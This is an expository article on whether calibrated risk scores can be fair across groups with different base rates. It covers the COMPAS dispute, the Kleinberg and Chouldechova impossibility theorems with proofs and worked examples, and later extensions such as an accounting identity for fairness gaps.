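# Can calibrated predictors be fair across groups with different base rates? The impossibility results and their bearing on recommender systems

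## Scores, base rates and three conditions of fairness

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a loan payment or commit another crime. Courts, banks and hospitals use such scores, and websites use them to rate posts and products by how likely a visitor is to click on them. Research on algorithmic fairness asks, among other things, whether these scores treat different groups of people alike. Much of this research grew out of a 2016 dispute about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool that American courts used to judge how likely a defendant was to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica published figures showing that the tool's errors differed greatly between Black and white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the tool, responded with figures showing that a given score corresponded to the same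 likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gave defendants a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answered themselves or officials filled in from records. The questions did not include race, but they covered topics such as whether a parent had ever gone to prison. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In Broward County, Florida, the score mainly informed decisions about whom to release before trial.

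ProPublica used a public records request to get the county's scores from 2013 and 2014, then searched court records for new arrests over the next two years. (A new arrest is not the same as a new crime, but both sides used arrests as their measure.) ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. The evidence that drew the most attention was a set of counts, which ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives in full. "Higher risk" here includes both medium and high scores.

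| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

Among defendants who had no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) had a higher-risk score, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Among those who did have a new arrest, the opposite error was more common for white defendants, 48% of whom had a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

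Northpointe instead counted the same 805 people as a share of the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk score, which gave an error rate of about 37%. For white defendants, the rate was 349 out of 854, or about 41%. By this measure, a higher-risk score was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The company's formal reply described the pattern ProPublica had found as "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores have different distributions. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant (Northpointe's later name) objected that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignored how much more often Black defendants in the data reoffended.

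The two totals are easy to mix up. ProPublica did so in its reply to the company, when it wrote that 45% of Black higher-risk defendants "were misclassified". The 45% is a share of the Black defendants who had no new arrest, whatever their score.

Northpointe had independent support from *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), in which Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed a subset of ProPublica's data using all three risk levels. Among defendants at low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. At medium risk the figures were 53% and 56%, and at high risk 73% and 75%. They concluded that a given score carried roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for either race. The remaining differences were small, but at each level Black defendants had new arrests a little more often than white defendants.

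Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the number of false alarms by grouping medium scores with high ones. Grouping them does add false alarms, but the gap between Black and white defendants remains when only high scores are counted. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported that Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to have a high score. Flores and colleagues, who criticized ProPublica's analysis, found a similar gap, with rates of 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

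ProPublica gave weaker evidence for its claim that different rates of reoffending could not explain its results. In its regression, Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, even after adjusting for criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender. But COMPAS also used factors such as schooling and employment, which the regression left out and which could explain the remaining gap. ProPublica also cited likelihood ratios, which compare how common a higher score is among people who reoffend with how common it is among people who don't. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white ones, from which ProPublica wrongly inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. In its own data, 59% of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The ratio measures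 how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending, and those odds were already higher for Black defendants.

The data also had a flaw that neither side noticed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had kept 998 people whose scores were too recent for a full two-year follow-up, simply because they had a new arrest. Without them, the share of Black defendants with a new arrest falls from 51% to 43%, and the share of white defendants from 39% to 30%. Among those with a higher-risk score, 55% of Black and 49% of white defendants have a new arrest after the correction, so the rates that Northpointe found nearly equal are slightly further apart. The figures of 45% and 23% do not change, because they cover only people with no new arrest, and the correction removed none of them.

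The correction did not settle the argument. ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that the system might be unbiased from the judge's point of view and biased from the defendant's. A judge who sees the score wants to know whether the defendant will reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad score anyway. Raghavan (2024), in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, describes the disagreement as one about the right way to measure bias, with both sides largely agreeing on the facts.

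### What calibration requires

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) put the two positions into a common mathematical form in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They start from a population in which each person either has or lacks some property, such as having a disease, wanting a product or going on to be arrested again. People who have the property are positive and the rest are negative. Here, Y is 1 for a positive person and 0 for a negative one, G is the person's group, and S is the score. P(A | B) is the share of cases with A among the cases with B.

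The base rate of a group is the share of its members who are positive:

P(Y = 1 | G = g)

In ProPublica's uncorrected data the base rates were 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants.

In this framework, a score is a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that a person is positive. COMPAS gave whole numbers from 1 to 10, but Raghavan points out that one can convert each to a probability by taking the fraction of all defendants with that score who were positive. This makes the scores accurate for all defendants pooled together, but not necessarily for each race separately.

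That further requirement is calibration within groups. Of the people in a group who get a score of 0.3, 30% should be positive, and the same should go for every other score and every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

Kleinberg and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that without it, people who use the score have a reason to consider group membership as well. If a score of 0.3 goes with a 40% risk in one group and a 20% risk in the other, they have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently. COMPAS had a similar problem with gender. ProPublica found that about 61% of the men with a high-risk label reoffended within two years, but only about 48% of the women. A judge who read the label the same way for both would overestimate the women's risk of reoffending.

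A weaker requirement often goes by the same name. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with that score are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 2)

The weaker condition does not require a score to equal the true probability. If 40% of the people who score 0.6 are positive in both groups, the score meets this condition but fails calibration within groups. "Equal meaning of scores" is a safer name for the weaker condition. The COMPAS figures bear directly on it, since a COMPAS score of 7 was never meant as a 70% probability.

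Calibration is a different thing from giving both groups the same scores on average, which is one version of statistical parity. With E for the average, statistical parity says:

E(S | G = 1) = E(S | G = 2)

For yes-or-no decisions, statistical parity requires that the same share of each group gets the higher-risk label. COMPAS gave higher-risk scores to 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants. A calibrated score could not come close to parity with the groups' base rates so far apart, because calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity suits hiring and admissions, where the law may require or favour equal proportions, but finds it hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

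### What balance requires

The two conditions on ProPublica's side of the argument look at people by what they turn out to be. Balance for the positive class says that positive people should get the same average score in both groups:

E(S | Y = 1, G = 1) = E(S | Y = 1, G = 2)

Balance for the negative class says the same of negative people:

E(S | Y = 0, G = 1) = E(S | Y = 0, G = 2)

Suppose the negative members of one group get higher scores on average than the negative members of the other. None of these people will reoffend, so as Kleinberg and colleagues put it, those in the first group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". The balance conditions compare only people with the same outcome, so unlike statistical parity, they allow a group with more positive members to have a higher average score overall.

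Judges and banks usually have to turn a score into a decision, and a simple way to do that is to flag everyone whose score is above some threshold t. There are then two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate is the share of negative people whom the threshold flags, and the false negative rate is the share of positive people whom it misses:

False positive rate = P(S > t | Y = 0, G = g)

False negative rate = P(S ≤ t | Y = 1, G = g)

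ProPublica reported a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 28% for Black defendants. These error rates are closely related to the balance conditions. If the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the average score of people in the negative class is the false positive rate, and the average score of people in the positive class is one minus the false negative rate.

Northpointe's preferred figure was the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are in fact positive:

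Positive predictive value = P(Y = 1 | S > t, G = g)

The false positive rate and the positive predictive value have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative outcome who were scored as positive, while the positive predictive value is the share of people scored as positive who had a positive outcome.

Chouldechova calls equal positive predictive values "predictive parity". Calibration doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a score is calibrated in two groups and people who score above 0.5 are flagged. In one group, half of the flagged people score 0.9 and half score 0.6, so 75% of them are positive. In the other, everyone flagged scores 0.6, so 60% are positive. Calibration does guarantee predictive parity when the score has only two values, one on each side of the threshold. For COMPAS, Chouldechova found that a given score had roughly the same meaning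 in each group and that predictive parity held at cutoffs of 4 and above, but that error rates differed between groups across the range of cutoffs.

### Two groups of 100

A small invented data set shows how all this can happen with no mistake in the scoring. Suppose a tool scores people using a single yes-or-no fact about each person. People have an 80% chance of being positive if the answer is yes and a 20% chance if it is no, so the tool scores them 0.8 and 0.2, regardless of group. The answer is yes for half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2.

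| | Score | People | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Group 1 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Group 2 | 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 0.2 | 80 | 16 | 64 |

Calibration holds in both groups because 40 out of 50 and 16 out of 20 are both 80%, and 10 out of 50 and 16 out of 80 are both 20%. The base rates are 50% in group 1 and 32% in group 2.

Both balance conditions fail, because group 1 has the higher average score among positive people and among negative people. Group 1 has 50 positive people, 40 with a score of 0.8 and 10 with a score of 0.2, so their average is (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.68. Group 2 has 32 positive people, 16 with each score, so their average is 0.50. Among negative people, the averages are (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.32 in group 1 and (4 × 0.8 + 64 × 0.2) / 68 = 0.235 in group 2.

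With a threshold of 0.5, everyone who scores 0.8 is flagged. This wrongly flags 10 of the 50 negatives in group 1 but only 4 of the 68 in group 2. It misses 10 of the 50 positives in group 1 and 16 of the 32 in group 2.

| With a threshold of 0.5 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |

This small example shows the COMPAS pattern. The group with the higher base rate has more false alarms, the group with the lower base rate has more misses, and a flag means the same in both. Group 2 has more misses because it has many more people with the low score, and the fifth of them who are positive make up half of the group's positive members, even though the tool did not single anyone out. A better scoring method would not help, because Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and the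 two balance conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Which group has cause to complain depends on what a flag leads to. If it means jail before trial, the tool's uncertainty harms the 10 negative people in group 1 who are flagged. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are used to direct help to the people most likely to reoffend. If a flag brings a place on a treatment programme, the 16 positive people in group 2 who are not flagged miss out.

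A recommender system also uses scores to choose which posts, products or adverts a person sees. It estimates how likely the person is to respond to each item and shows the items with the highest estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues use the example of adverts related to professional football, which has a mostly male audience, and ask whether a man and a woman who are equally interested in the product are equally likely to see the advert. Calibration requires that an estimated chance of clicking means the same for men as for women. Balance for the positive class requires that women who want to see the advert get the same estimate, on average, as men who want to see it. If men are group 1 and women are group 2, an advert shown to everyone who scores 0.8 reaches 80% of the interested men but only 50% of the interested women, even though the scores are calibrated for both.

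## Why the three conditions cannot all hold

The scores in the two-group example are calibrated but fail both balance conditions. By the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, no other way of scoring the same 200 people could satisfy all three conditions unless it predicted every outcome perfectly.

### The theorem

In the model behind the proof, a scorer is given a set of facts about each person, called a feature vector. It cannot distinguish between people with the same feature vector, although some of them turn out positive and others negative. It is also given the fraction of people with each feature vector who are positive. In the two-group example, the fractions are 80% for the feature vector "yes" and 20% for "no". Real scorers have to estimate these fractions and often get them wrong, but the impossibility still applies to them because it holds even when the fractions are known exactly.

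A scoring rule sorts people into bins and gives everyone in a bin the same score. It can put people with different feature vectors into one bin and randomly split people with the same feature vector between bins. A yes-or-no decision is a scoring rule with two bins.

By the theorem, a rule can satisfy calibration within groups and both balance conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the fraction of positive people is 0% or 100% for every feature vector. In the second case, the scorer can tell with certainty who is positive.

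The three conditions are easy to meet when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, every score is one or zero. With equal base rates, the scorer can give everyone the base rate. If 30% of each group is positive and everyone scores 0.3, the scores are calibrated and the average is 0.3 for positives and negatives in both groups, but the scores can't tell people apart.

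Even when base rates are equal, more useful scores can violate the three conditions. Suppose half of each group is positive. The scorer can divide group 1 into people with an 80% chance of being positive and people with a 20% chance, but has no information that separates the members of group 2. The most accurate scores are then 0.8 and 0.2 in group 1 and 0.5 for everyone in group 2. These scores are calibrated, but positive people average 0.68 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2. To satisfy all three conditions, the scorer would have to ignore the information about group 1 and give everyone 0.5. In other cases, more useful scores can satisfy all three conditions, but they may be hard to find. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if everyone with the same features must get the same score, deciding whether such scores exist is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

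### The proof

The first step is to add up the scores in a group. Calibration means that 80% of the people in a bin with a score of 0.8 are positive, so the scores in that bin add up to its number of positives. In group 1, for example, the 50 people who score 0.8 have a total score of 40, and 40 of them are positive. The same holds for every bin, so a group's total score equals its number of positives, which is 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = 50 in group 1 and 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32 in group 2.

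The second step divides this total between negative and positive people. Let N be the size of the group and m its number of positives, and let x and y be the average scores of its negatives and positives. The negatives have a total score of (N − m)x and the positives have a total of my, so

(N − m)x + my = m

For the two groups in the example, this gives

50x + 50y = 50

68x + 32y = 32

So far, x and y can differ between the groups, and with the tool's scores they do. Group 1 has x = 0.32 and y = 0.68, while group 2 has x = 0.235 and y = 0.50, and each pair satisfies its own group's equation.

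The balance conditions require the same x and y to satisfy both equations. The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the second gives 68x + 32 − 32x = 32, or 36x = 0. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1.

Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the negatives can average 0 only if they all score 0, and the positives can average 1 only if they all score 1. This would be perfect prediction, which is impossible in the example because the tool cannot distinguish the 40 positive people in group 1 who answered yes from the 10 negative people who also answered yes.

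The general case works the same way. With p = m/N for the base rate, each group's equation becomes a straight line:

y = 1 − ((1 − p)/p) × x

Every such line passes through the point of perfect prediction, x = 0, y = 1, and the base rate determines its slope. The slope is −1 for group 1 and about −2.1 for group 2. Lines with different slopes meet only once, so two groups with different base rates can have the same averages only if prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the two lines are the same and the groups can have the same averages at any point on it.

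A calibrated score with no information about individuals gives each person their group's base rate, which puts group 1 at x = y = 0.5 and group 2 at x = y = 0.32. As prediction improves, negatives score lower and positives score higher on average, so each group moves up its own line. The two groups meet only when prediction is perfect.

Kleinberg and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose more women than men carry a certain disease, and a test estimates each person's chance of being a carrier. Unless the test is perfect, at least one of three things must be true: its estimates are systematically off for at least one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other. Knowing more about the disease does not change this unless it makes the test perfect.

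### Yes-or-no decisions

Chouldechova proved a similar result for decisions, using the error rates and the positive predictive value. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates and PPV for the positive predictive value. In a group with base rate p, the true positives make up p(1 − FNR) of all members and the false positives make up (1 − p)FPR. The PPV is the share of flagged people who are true positives, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Therefore

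(1 − p)FPR / (p(1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the two-group example, with a threshold of 0.5, the identity gives the false positive rates found by counting:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Group 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.9% |

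If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are equal, and the false positive rates differ by the same ratio as the first factor. Suppose the tool also flagged 80% of the positives in group 2, and 80% of the people it flagged were still positive. Group 2's false positive rate would rise to 9.4%, still less than half of group 1's. For COMPAS, the first factor is 1.06 for Black defendants, whose base rate is 51%, and 0.65 for white defendants, whose base rate is 39%. Chouldechova concluded that the error rates had to differ at any threshold where the tool's positive predictive values were equal.

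*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that the identity allows equal error rates and equal positive predictive values if there are no false positives. A test that produces no false positives and finds half of the positives in each group has a false positive rate of 0, a false negative rate of 50% and a positive predictive value of 100% in both groups, although it is far from perfect. But an unflagged person is more likely to be positive in group 1 (25 of 75, or 33%) than in group 2 (16 of 84, or 19%). Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem doesn't have this exception, because it requires calibration within groups, which covers the low bin as well as the high one and so rules this test out.

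Calibrated scores can still give two groups different positive predictive values. The positive predictive value above a threshold is the average score of the people above it, and calibration does not make that average equal across groups. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, stress that this happens even if every score is the person's true probability. They contrast calibration with a stricter form of balance, in which scores have the same distribution among the positives of both groups, and likewise among the negatives. Any threshold on such a score produces equal error rates across the groups.

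Benger and Ligett also show how to recover equal predictive values from calibrated scores. Their method uses each person's group as well as their score, and may decide some cases at random. It equalises both the positive predictive value and the false omission rate, which is the share of unflagged people who are positive. A group's base rate is the average of these two figures, weighted by the shares of its members who are flagged and not flagged. The common positive predictive value must therefore be higher than both groups' base rates, and the common false omission rate lower than both. The method must also flag a larger share of the group with the higher base rate.

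Calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives an example with two groups of 50, one with 40 positives and the other with 10. A classifier flags every positive person and a fifth of the negatives in each group, so the error rates are equal. Each flagged person's score is the fraction of positives among those flagged in their group, which is 40/42 (about 0.95) in the first group and 10/18 (about 0.56) in the second. Everyone else gets 0. These scores are calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 reproduces the classifier's decisions. They are not balanced, since positive people average 0.95 in the first group and 0.56 in the second.

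This is consistent with the impossibility theorems because calibration applies to the scores and equal error rates apply to the decisions. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) worked out when both can hold. For a cutoff c, the decisions must have equal error rates across groups, and in each group at least a share c of the flagged people, but less than a share c of the unflagged people, must be positive. Whether such decisions exist depends on the base rates, the cutoff and how informative the data are. Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and removed the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. By Chouldechova's identity, the share of flagged people who are positive then has to differ between the two groups, as it does in the blog's example. A judge who saw only the flag would therefore lack important information about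 the defendant that the score provides.

### What the proof assumes

The proof applies to any method of scoring. A formula, a neural network and a judge who estimates each defendant's risk by intuition all face the same constraint, as does a panel of judges who combine these methods. Kleinberg and colleagues make this point, and Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, makes it for yes-or-no predictions. The groups can also consist of adverts or news stories instead of people, with "positive" meaning that a visitor clicks.

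The theorem applies whether or not the scorer knows which group a person belongs to. The scoring rules in the model use only feature vectors, but these vectors can encode race or gender if one splits each vector into two, one for each group.

The conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as income, rather than binary. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) constructed an imperfect predictor that satisfies the natural versions of calibration and balance even though the groups have different average outcomes.

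The proof also takes the base rates as given. Each person in the data is already labeled positive or negative, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no assumption about where those labels came from. The theorem holds whether the labels record arrests or the underlying conduct, but the base rates might be quite different if the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine whether the difference between two measured base rates is real.

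### When the conditions hold only approximately

Exact equality is a lot to ask of any real score. Kleinberg and colleagues' second result, Theorem 1.2, allows each condition to fail by a small relative error ε. With ε = 0.01, the number of positives in each bin may differ by 1% from the number that the score implies, and the average scores of the two groups' positives may differ by 1%, as may those of the negatives. In that case, either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or the positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

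f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

f(ε) approaches 0 as ε does, so scores that nearly satisfy the conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But f(ε) is much larger than ε. For an error of 1%, it is about 0.105. The base rates in the two-group example differ by 0.18, which is more than 0.105, so the positives in both groups would need an average score of at least 0.895, far above their actual averages of 0.68 and 0.50. For an error of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32, which is more than the difference between the base rates, so the theorem doesn't rule out anything for these two groups. For the COMPAS base rates, it stops ruling out anything once the error exceeds about 1.2%.

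Scores may still be unable to come within 5% of satisfying all three conditions, because the formula for f(ε) comes from one particular proof and need not be the tightest bound. Matsui Smola and Smola have a tighter one. Suppose a score is calibrated and neither balance condition fails by more than τ, now measured as a plain difference between averages. Then the average distance between a person's score and their outcome (1 or 0) is at most τ divided by the difference between the base rates. With τ = 0.05, this limit is 0.05/0.18, or about 0.28, in each group of the example. The tool's scores are off by 0.32 on average in both groups, and no calibrated score based on the same yes-or-no fact can do better. Since 0.32 exceeds 0.28, any such score must fail at least one balance condition by more than 0.05, which Theorem 1.2 was too weak to establish.

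### Weaker calibration and other pairs of conditions

Calibration applies to every score separately, but the proof uses only the consequence that a group's average score equals its base rate. This suggests that weaker conditions than calibration would lead to the same conflict.

*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) studies one such condition, base rate tracking, which requires only that the difference between two groups' average scores equal the difference between their base rates. If the tool in the two-group example added 0.1 to everyone's score, the scores would no longer be calibrated, but the averages would be 0.60 and 0.42, which still differ by 0.18, as the base rates do. The paper proves that even this condition is incompatible with equalised odds, the stricter form of balance that compares whole distributions of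 scores.

A short calculation shows why, and equal averages are enough for it. The average score in a group is (1 − p)x + py, which is the same as x + p(y − x). If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in both groups, so the averages differ by

(p₁ − p₂)(y − x)

Suppose that in both groups, negatives have an average score of x and positives have an average score of y. If the base rates are p₁ and p₂, the groups' average scores differ by (p₁ − p₂)(y − x). Base rate tracking requires this difference to equal p₁ − p₂. When the base rates differ, y − x must be 1, and because scores lie between 0 and 1, the negatives must average 0 and the positives 1. Base rate tracking is a weaker condition than calibration, so the conflict is not a result of asking for too much precision from calibration.

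Equal meaning of scores, the other weak form of calibration, also conflicts with equalised odds. If each score, such as a 7, corresponds to the same share of positives in both groups, replacing it with that share produces calibrated scores. The new scores still satisfy equalised odds, because relabelling scores the same way for everyone keeps identical distributions identical. By the original theorem, the new scores must then be perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the result in this form, which suits COMPAS better than the original because COMPAS scores were never probabilities.

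The same calculation covers statistical parity, which requires the groups to have equal average scores. If both balance conditions also hold, (p₁ − p₂)(y − x) must be 0, so when the base rates differ, positives and negatives have the same average score. For the stricter versions of both conditions, which compare whole distributions, Matsui Smola and Smola show that the score contains no information about the outcome. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommend checking whether base rates differ before relying on statistical parity.

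Miconi extended the conflict between error rates and predictive values to a third measure, the number of people flagged divided by the number who are actually positive. This ratio measures how harsh a test is towards a group. In the two-group example, the tool flags 50 people in group 1, where 50 are positive, and 20 people in group 2, where 32 are positive, so the ratios are 1 and 0.625. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the ratio was about 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants. Someone could object to COMPAS because of this difference alone, without comparing error rates.

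The ratio is connected to the error rates by a simple formula:

flagged / positive = (1 − FNR) + FPR × (1 − p)/p

If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, the last factor differs, and so does the ratio, unless there are no false positives. Miconi shows that the ratio conflicts with the predictive values in the same way. If any one of the three kinds of measure is equal across groups, at least part of each of the others must differ, except for perfect predictors and those that flag everyone or no one. Some combinations remain possible because error rates and predictive values each consist of two figures. For example, a predictor could have the same harshness ratio, positive predictive value and false negative rate in both groups, as long as the false positive rates differ.

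### Finite checklists of criteria

These results all concern particular combinations of conditions. Matsui Smola and Smola showed that no list of criteria, however long, is enough to certify that an algorithm is fair, because there is always another criterion that it fails. They call this result the Pokémon theorem.

In the basic version, a criterion compares the two groups' averages of some quantity calculated from people's features, and the groups pass if the averages are equal. The quantity could be age, or it could be 1 for everyone a classifier flags and 0 for everyone else, in which case the averages are the shares flagged. By the theorem, if the distribution of features differs between the groups at all, then for any finite list of criteria that the groups pass, there is another criterion that they fail.

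Two groups can pass every test on a list of criteria and still differ. Given a list of k criteria and a group that contains many types of people, we can create a second group by changing the shares of k + 2 of these types. The changes must add up to zero and leave each of the k averages the same. This gives k + 1 linear equations with k + 2 unknowns, which always have a solution in which some of the changes are not zero. The second group then passes every test on the list, although its members are distributed differently from those of the first. If we add another criterion, the same construction works with one more type.

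In the full proof, the difference between the groups is a vector in an infinite-dimensional space. Each criterion measures this vector along one direction, so any finite list of criteria leaves some directions unmeasured. The groups fail the criterion that points along the difference. Matsui Smola and Smola extend the argument to error rates and calibration by comparing other distributions, such as that of the features among positive people only. The theorem holds only if people can vary in infinitely many ways. If only d different feature vectors are possible, d − 1 well-chosen criteria are enough to show that the distributions are equal.

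Unlike the earlier results, the Pokémon theorem holds even when the base rates are equal. It also has a weaker connection to fairness. Each of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions corresponds to a complaint that somebody might make, while the criterion that a checklist misses could be an obscure combination of features that nobody has reason to care about. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a remaining difference matters for a decision depends on the application. A short list can also cover most of the difference in practice. When they chose the criteria that capture the most variation in the data, 2 were enough to cover 90% of the squared difference between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, while two data sets on income needed 12 and 30.

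The theorem also leads back to the original impossibility result. Infinitely many criteria, such as equal error rates at every possible threshold, can certify equalised odds for a score. With base rates that differ, a calibrated score that passes them all has to be perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola calculated how quickly a growing list forces a calibrated score in that direction. If the score satisfies the best k criteria for equalised odds, the average distance between score and outcome is at most

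1 / (√(k + 1) × |p₁ − p₂|)

The bound is loose. For the two-group example, it only drops below 1, the largest distance possible, when the list reaches 30 criteria.

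## How large the conflict is, and what can be kept

Elzayn and Goldin found an equation for how far an imperfect score violates Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions when base rates differ. The equation also helps in judging partial workarounds to the impossibility theorem, each of which keeps some of the conditions and gives up something else.

### The accounting identity

The equation holds for any score that is globally calibrated, which means that it is calibrated for both groups pooled together, though not necessarily for each one. For such a score,

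imbalance + miscalibration = MSE × D

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (S − Y)² over everyone. D is the share of positives who belong to group 1 minus the share of negatives who do, so it is zero when the base rates are equal. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

Both terms on the left are weighted sums of gaps between the groups, each taken as group 1 minus group 2. Imbalance sums the gaps in average score among positives and among negatives. Miscalibration sums the gaps in the share of positives at each score. Each gap's weight is the fraction of the population it concerns multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is group 1's share of those people. A gap therefore counts most when it concerns many people and the two groups are evenly mixed among them.

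In the two-group example, a person who scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of a squared error of 0.04 and a 20% chance of one of 0.64, which averages 0.16. The average for a score of 0.2 is the same, so the MSE is 0.16. Group 1 has 50 of the 82 positives (61%) and 50 of the 118 negatives (42%), which makes D about 0.186. The total is 0.16 × 0.186, or about 0.0298. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so all of it must be imbalance:

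| | Gap in average score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives | 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 | 0.41 × 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.098 | 0.0176 |
| Negatives | 0.32 − 0.235 = 0.085 | 0.59 × 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.144 | 0.0122 |
| Total | | | 0.0298 |

The proof uses covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If we sort people into categories, the covariance of two quantities is the average covariance within the categories plus the covariance of the category averages. The proof applies this rule, the law of total covariance, twice. G is 1 for people in group 1 and 0 for people in group 2.

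Sort people by score first. Among people with the same score, outcome and group can only vary together if the score is miscalibrated, and the average covariance inside the categories turns out to be exactly the weighted miscalibration. Between categories, the average outcome at each score is the score itself, because of global calibration. So

Cov(Y, G) = miscalibration + Cov(S, G)

Now sort the same people by outcome. Among people with the same outcome, score and group vary together only if the scores are imbalanced, so

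Cov(S, G) = imbalance + Cov(average score given Y, share in group 1 given Y)

Combining the two lines, imbalance plus miscalibration equals Cov(Y, G) minus the last covariance, which in the example is 0.0450 − 0.0152 = 0.0298. When there are only two outcomes, Cov(Y, G) is Var(Y) × D and the last covariance is Var(Y) × D × (y − x), where Var(Y) is the variance of the outcome, x is the average score of all negatives, and y is the average score of all positives. The difference is Var(Y) × (1 − (y − x)) × D, which equals MSE × D for a globally calibrated score.

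The original theorem follows from this. If all three conditions hold, the left-hand side is zero, so either the MSE is zero and prediction is perfect, or D is zero and the base rates are equal.

### Accuracy and fairness interventions

D depends only on the population. Anyone who designs a score can change the total only by changing its accuracy. Suppose the tool in the example used a better question, which separated people with a 90% chance of being positive from people with a 10% chance. The MSE would fall to 0.09 and the total to about 0.017. Less accurate scores have the opposite effect:

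| Scores for the same 200 people | MSE | Total | Type of unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.2, as before | 0.160 | 0.0298 | All imbalance |
| Each group's base rate | 0.234 | 0.0435 | All imbalance |
| 0.41 for everyone | 0.242 | 0.0450 | All miscalibration |

Giving everyone a score of 0.41 satisfies both balance conditions perfectly, but the miscalibration it creates is about 1.5 times the imbalance it removes.

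The total sets a minimum on the gaps, which cannot add up to less than it when their signs are ignored. It does not measure how unfair a score is, because gaps with opposite signs can cancel. In the previous section's example with equal base rates, positives averaged 0.68 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, while negatives averaged 0.32 and 0.5. The gaps are 0.18 and −0.18, and the total is zero, even though the scores treat the groups differently. The weights also do not reflect moral importance. If group 1 were 1% of the population, even a severe gap would contribute very little to the total, though it would matter just as much to the people in that group.

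Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and on data about American incomes, German loan applicants and a Portuguese bank's customers. They trained four types of classifier with a growing number of features and recalibrated each one. The measured gaps added up to roughly the total the identity predicts. Since the identity is a theorem, this is mainly a check that it works on finite samples. As they added features, the total fell, but its division between imbalance and miscalibration shifted.

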